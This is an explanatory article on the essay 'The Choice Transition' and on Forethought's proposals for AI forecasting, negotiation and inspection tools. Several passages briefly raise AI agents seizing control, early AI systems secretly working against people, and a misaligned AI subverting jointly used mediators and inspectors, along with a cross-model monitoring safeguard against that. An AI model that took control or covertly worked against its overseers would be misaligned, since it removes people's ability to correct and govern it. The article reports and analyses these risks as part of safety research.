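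Cotton-Barratt and Douglas base their claim of permanence mainly on foresight. A far-sighted power could notice a new force early and keep it out, whereas evolution had no foresight and so could not prevent the rise of culture. They say little about how such a power would keep its own values for millions of years. Assadi offers part of an answer. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but advanced AI systems need not die. They could also preserve detailed information about values without copying errors, and it may be possible to reset them if their goals drift. Assadi also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state might be very stable because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

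A commenter on LessWrong asked how the Choice Transition compared with psychohistory, the science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels that predicts the behaviour of whole populations centuries ahead. In reply, one author gave another reason to expect steering to grow once it starts. The author had not read the books for a long time, but remembered a world in which choice and other forces are finely balanced. The author found this implausible, because anyone who could control the distant future that much should be able to control the nearer future even better.

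Someone who can predict long-run trends cannot always predict particular events. Climate scientists can predict that summers will be hotter in fifty years, but nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next month. A steerer might likewise foresee broad trends and miss a sudden threat. In Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels, for example, an unforeseen mutant called the Mule conquers much of the galaxy and upsets a thousand-year plan.

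Elias Schmied, a blogger, thinks surprises of this kind are hard to rule out. In a comment on *The Choice Transition*, he objected that permanent steering would require controlling all competition forever, including any selection within the steerers' own learning. He considers this difficult but not necessarily impossible.

In *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, Schmied (2026) also warns against taking too much comfort from human progress. A competitive process at first grows by using whatever agents are available, and those agents benefit. Chickens did well out of early farming, because people fed them and their numbers grew, but the same economic growth later produced factory farms. Schmied calls the good period a "Darwinian honeymoon" and argues that the dominant agents should expect one even if something is about to replace them, since the growth that produces their replacement benefits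 them first. Schmied claims only that rising wealth and power are weaker evidence about the future than they seem, not that AI will outcompete humans or that humans will end up like chickens. If Schmied is right, the moon landings and the eradication of smallpox do not show that humans are on the way to taking control of history.

Steerers can leave most competition alone, despite the objection that they would have to control all of it. The definition requires only that they keep their position and have some control over the forces that arise among them. Restaurants can compete for customers indefinitely without threatening a government. Much learning by trial and error is also harmless. A laboratory can test thousands of possible drugs and keep the best ones without any of them gaining power over it. Promotion within the steering body is more dangerous, because it favours people who are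 good at getting promoted, and they then decide whom to promote next.

Schmied's point about "forever" is harder to answer. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a steering power would have to keep its yearly risk of losing control to about one in 1.4 million. To have any chance of lasting forever, it would have to keep reducing that risk. Caplan points out that a regime can follow the rule "avoid all change" more easily than it can avoid only the changes that threaten it. Steerers who still wanted to learn would have to follow the harder rule, and they could lose control with any mistake.

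## How AI bears on the transition, the authors' strategy and the essay's reception

AI could give steerers more of the foresight and coordination that humanity lacks, and could also change who the steerers are. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list six ways AI may matter for a Choice Transition. One works against a transition, because competing AI systems could put pressure on anyone who spends resources on steering. The other five make a transition more likely or bring it closer.

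### Foresight and coordination

AI systems could help people see where the world is heading and find plans that work over the long term. The history of the ozone layer suggests the benefits and limits of such foresight. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy ozone, and governments agreed on limits in 1987. Better foresight might have shortened the four decades before the warning, but not necessarily the thirteen years after it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas likewise doubt that any single level of foresight would be enough for a transition, because so much depends on coordination.

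In a large organisation, few people understand the whole plan. An AI system that understood it could answer everyone's questions at once. A nurse running out of doses in a vaccination campaign could ask whom to vaccinate first and get an answer that fitted the national plan. AI could also check local decisions against the organisation's goals. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope it could do so without a disastrous loss of privacy, but do not explain how.

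Lack of time often keeps organisations from reaching agreements. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, far too many for diplomats to look for a good bargain in each. AI proxies could negotiate instead and bring finished agreements to their governments for approval. Secrecy is another obstacle. Two AI companies might each be willing to delay a risky project if the other did, but neither wants to reveal how far it has got. Each could brief a temporary AI agent, let the two agents negotiate, and have both deleted afterwards, so that the companies learned only what was agreed. The agreement itself might still reveal something, since a company that readily accepts a long delay is probably not close to finishing.

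*The Choice Transition* also describes new kinds of agreement. Parties that cannot rely on each other's promises could jointly build an AI system and give it the power to carry out their deal. In Assadi's example of two countries that split disputed resources 60–40, such a system could hand over the resources in stages and stop if the stronger country demanded more. AI inspectors could examine secret sites and report only whether a country was keeping to the terms. Both ideas need software that every party can trust, and the contest to write inspection software that cheats shows how hard that is.

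### Who would hold the power

AI agents could end up steering some or all of the future, whether people gave them control or lost it to them. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also consider mixtures of people and AI. A person with a very good AI adviser may still be best described as a person with better abilities, but a government that used AI for planning and people for some judgements might be a new kind of steerer. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. If a central bank's committee votes on interest rates but has followed its AI system's recommendation every time for ten years, it isn't obvious whether the committee or the AI is setting them.

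AI may also put power into fewer hands. The essay gives four reasons:

- If machines do the work, elites need workers less and have less reason to keep democratic institutions.
- If AI progress is fast, the leading project may pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps far enough to dominate them.
- Rulers today have to rely on deputies they cannot fully trust. Advanced AI could let a small group, or a single AI system, manage a large domain in detail without them.
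- Better ways of finding out and combining what voters want could make people willing to give elected leaders much more power.

The fourth reason is the only one that works through consent, and it could lead to a very different transition from the other three. Even concentrated power would not be enough without foresight and internal unity. A transition with many choosers would also require the participants to reconcile different preferences and predict how they would all react to one another. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the participants could probably do both.

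### Automated research and the pace of change

Automated research could bring all these changes at nearly the same time. If AI systems do AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, which may cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress. Automated AI research was still mostly a prospect when the essay appeared in 2024, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research.

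How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work people still do. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old pace, research would go five times as fast. At 95%, it would go twenty times as fast. The last few steps of automation could therefore speed up research more than all the earlier ones, and people might have little warning.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas conclude that a Choice Transition could come soon after AI transforms the economy. They think it could also be abrupt, with little time between a world in which nobody can steer and one in which somebody steers very well. And it could be uneven, with some actors completing a transition while others are still bewildered by changes they have had no time to adjust to.

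### A transition before the hardest problems

In an appendix, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas briefly describe what they would aim for. They agree with much of the usual thinking on AI risk, including that AI agents might seize control. They therefore consider work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, very important. But they think "what are we trying to do?" should come before "what are we trying to avoid?", because AI is a risk that humanity has to pass through, unlike an asteroid strike, which is a risk every year however things change on earth.

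Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect AI to transform the world before it can take control of the future from humans. They are not certain, and they think the danger that early AI systems will secretly work against people deserves some attention, but they think most of the risk comes midway through an intelligence explosion. If they are right, there will be a period in which AI can greatly improve human understanding and cooperation but cannot yet take over.

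Their "promising target" is a Choice Transition led by humans during that period, before anyone has to face the hardest parts of alignment. They think some of the best outcomes might come from a broad coalition that could bring about the transition before any single actor could seize control. They doubt this is possible today but think it may become possible in time. The attraction is that a world able to act together could choose to be very cautious with AI, whereas competitors who slow down may lose.

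The plan depends on several things happening in the right order:

1. Useful tools must arrive before dangerous AI systems. The same general progress produces both, and a system that could broker a treaty between great powers would have to understand strategy and persuasion very well. If the dangerous systems came first, people would have to solve hard alignment problems before they could trust the tools.
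2. Institutions must have time to use the tools. The United States proposed a draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1965, and the treaty took effect in March 1970. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, a negotiation of that length would take up about 45 years' worth of progress. AI could shorten the talks, but legislatures would still have to ratify the result.
3. The coalition must form before one company or country gets too far ahead. A clear leader would have less to gain from joining, and might carry out a transition alone.

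The essay predicts that AI will speed up change and concentrate power, which makes the second and third conditions look doubtful. Douglas (2025) defended a closely related strategy in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*. He argued that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if humanity destroys itself, the cause will be poor reasoning, poor cooperation or badly steered institutions. If all three improved past some threshold, he argued, people could remove most of the risk they create. He suggested that reaching this threshold might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment.

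When commenters on *AI for societal uplift as a path to victory* pressed Douglas on timing, Douglas agreed that the approach "definitely" fails if AI progress is really fast, but thought it might work at the pace of mid-2025 if people were fast enough at everything else. Since then AI has taken on more of the research, so there is probably less time. Douglas also accepted that no society reaches a point where its problems are over. The realistic aim is a tipping point after which people can keep solving new problems. Douglas noted that a dictator or a misaligned AI system could also stop a civilization from destroying itself, so the difficult part is doing so while preserving what is good.

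### Building the tools early

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas wrote that their view made them more positive about developing AI that improves reasoning and coordination. Four months after the essay, Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob set out a programme for such work in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could handle the arrival of very advanced AI. They recommend three clusters of applications. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters, help people see problems coming. Coordination tools, such as automated negotiators and treaty inspectors, help people agree on a response. The third cluster deals with particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research or screening orders for synthetic DNA that could be used to make a pandemic virus.

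Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so the reason to work on them is to make them available sooner. Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in April and the tool for managing it in June. Speeding up the tool by three months would make it available before the capability. Developers could speed up a tool by collecting training data, writing tests that measure success, persuading AI companies to set aside computing power, or making the product easier to use. One team can usually do this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires wide agreement.

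Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that "perhaps around 30%" of people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) should already focus on such applications, and that the share could later rise above half. They argue that the existential-risk field has neglected this work relative to its importance, and that many people can do it in parallel without competing for a few positions of political influence. These arguments support expanding the work but do not establish any particular percentage.

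Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, consider why early work on AI tools might be wasted. Market forces could fill the same gap within a year or two. New AI systems could make a tool obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. And once AI can write the tools itself, anyone could easily copy years of work. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* goes further on this last point, predicting that anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. Early work is therefore most valuable if it helps at a crucial moment or produces something that remains scarce, such as data from slow experiments. Some tools could also speed up AI in general, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would consider a drawback if it left less time to prepare. They expect this effect to be very small for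 negotiation tools.

This interest in tools predates the essay. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) appeared three months earlier. Cotton-Barratt says only that *The Choice Transition* fed into later thinking about the value of speeding up epistemic and coordination tools.

### Two of the proposed tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several epistemic tools that near-term AI could support. One would extend "community notes" to the whole internet, so that misleading content anywhere came with context that a large proportion of readers found helpful. The social network X already has such a system for its own posts. Users write notes and rate one another's, and the core of the algorithm predicts each rating like this:

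rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one political side likes a note, the algorithm attributes the ratings to the last term, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. A note needs a high score to appear, so it usually needs support from people who tend to disagree. This makes the system hard for one side to capture. But a note may never appear on a false belief that one side holds dear, or on a mistake that both sides share.

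Automated negotiation is one of the coordination tools in Forethought's series. Each party would tell an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegates would negotiate through a neutral mediator that could receive confidential information without passing it on. The mediator would look for deals, which the parties could accept or reject. Such a system could compare thousands of possible deals in minutes, but the parties would still have an incentive to lie, since a buyer willing to pay 80 could try to get a lower price by claiming a limit of 60.

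In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no complete solution under standard assumptions. Suppose the lowest price a seller would accept and the highest price a buyer would pay are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each person knows only their own. A deal could benefit both sides half of the time. Yet if nobody subsidises the trade or forces anyone to take part, even under the best possible rules they trade only when the buyer's price is at least 25 above the seller's, which happens about 28% of the time. The missed deals are the less valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the total possible gain. Coordination tools can therefore do a lot of good without producing every agreement that would help everyone.

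### Cliques, threats and saboteurs

The same tools could help a small group take power. Forethought warns that coordination tools might let cliques gain control at everyone else's expense. In *Epistemics and coordination*, a later post, Douglas argues that AI may let small groups collude before it lets everybody cooperate smoothly. Tools that turn computing power into better decisions also favour those with the most computing power.

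Commitment tools add the risk of extortion. A country that would lose a fortune by cutting off its neighbour's gas cannot easily threaten to do so, because the neighbour knows it would probably back down. The threat would become credible if the country could give control of the valve to an AI system that was bound to close it unless the neighbour paid. Every country would then have a reason to commit itself first. Binding agreements could also lock in a mistake before people were wise enough to choose well. The Twelfth Amendment corrected one such mistake in the US Constitution, but an AI system built to resist all changes to a treaty would block corrections.

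A jointly built enforcement system could also be sabotaged. If AI delegates, mediators and inspectors all worked within government, a hacker or misaligned AI that gained control of them could influence many decisions at once. One safeguard is to run older, cheaper models on the same cases and investigate any disagreements with the new ones. This helps less if the models share a flaw, as models from a single company may well do.

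Epistemic tools could work against power grabs. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* argues that courts are more likely to resist a president if everyone can see that an action is an attempt to gain power. But manipulators can use AI too. *AI for epistemics* concludes that making sense of the world could become easier or harder, and that early trends may reinforce themselves. Douglas also doubts that better public deliberation would be enough if people had lost all their leverage, as "Gradual Disempowerment" says they might.

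Forethought's researchers answer these concerns by favouring defence-oriented designs. They expect someone to build coordination tools anyway and would rather see careful developers start early, choose versions that are hard to abuse and make them widely available. They are fairly confident about open tools, such as an AI facilitator that finds points of agreement in a public meeting. This confidence is reasonable, because making conversation easier should help a thousand citizens more than five plotters, who can already talk among themselves. Secrecy, however, helps plotters, and a coalition of rival states would need confidential bargaining and inspection. The safest tools may therefore not be the ones that the essay's strategy most requires.

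Douglas points out that some people would accept a higher risk to everyone if faster AI progress might save their ageing parents, and that some would rather see the world destroyed than see an enemy win. These people may understand the situation well. A broad coalition would have to bargain with them or leave them out, and the rules for bargaining would favour somebody, so no design can fully solve the problem. Douglas still supports the work, but doubts that even the best start-ups will do much for democratic oversight and international cooperation, the areas that matter most and are slow to adopt new technology.

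### A small audience

"The Choice Transition" has attracted little public discussion. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the only comment is an automated summary from the forum's team. On Substack, Schmied called the essay "so underrated" and explained why permanent steering would be hard. On LessWrong, readers compared it with Lewis and Asimov.

Both authors reviewed the essay on LessWrong about a year after it appeared. Douglas, who admitted to being biased, was "pretty happy" with it, still referred to it fairly often, and called it a proper attempt to find a short but useful way of thinking about the whole course of history. Cotton-Barratt was also happy with it and often wanted to send people the link, but sometimes wished it were shorter. Cotton-Barratt also found that the term "choice transition" had not caught on, and thought they had done more to spread the general idea than the term.

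Douglas has since called "The Choice Transition" one of the most underrated pieces he has contributed to. In "Epistemics and coordination", he describes it as basically an attempt to explain how epistemic and coordination tools could bring humanity to a stable position where it could avoid disasters and gradually build a good future by its own choice.
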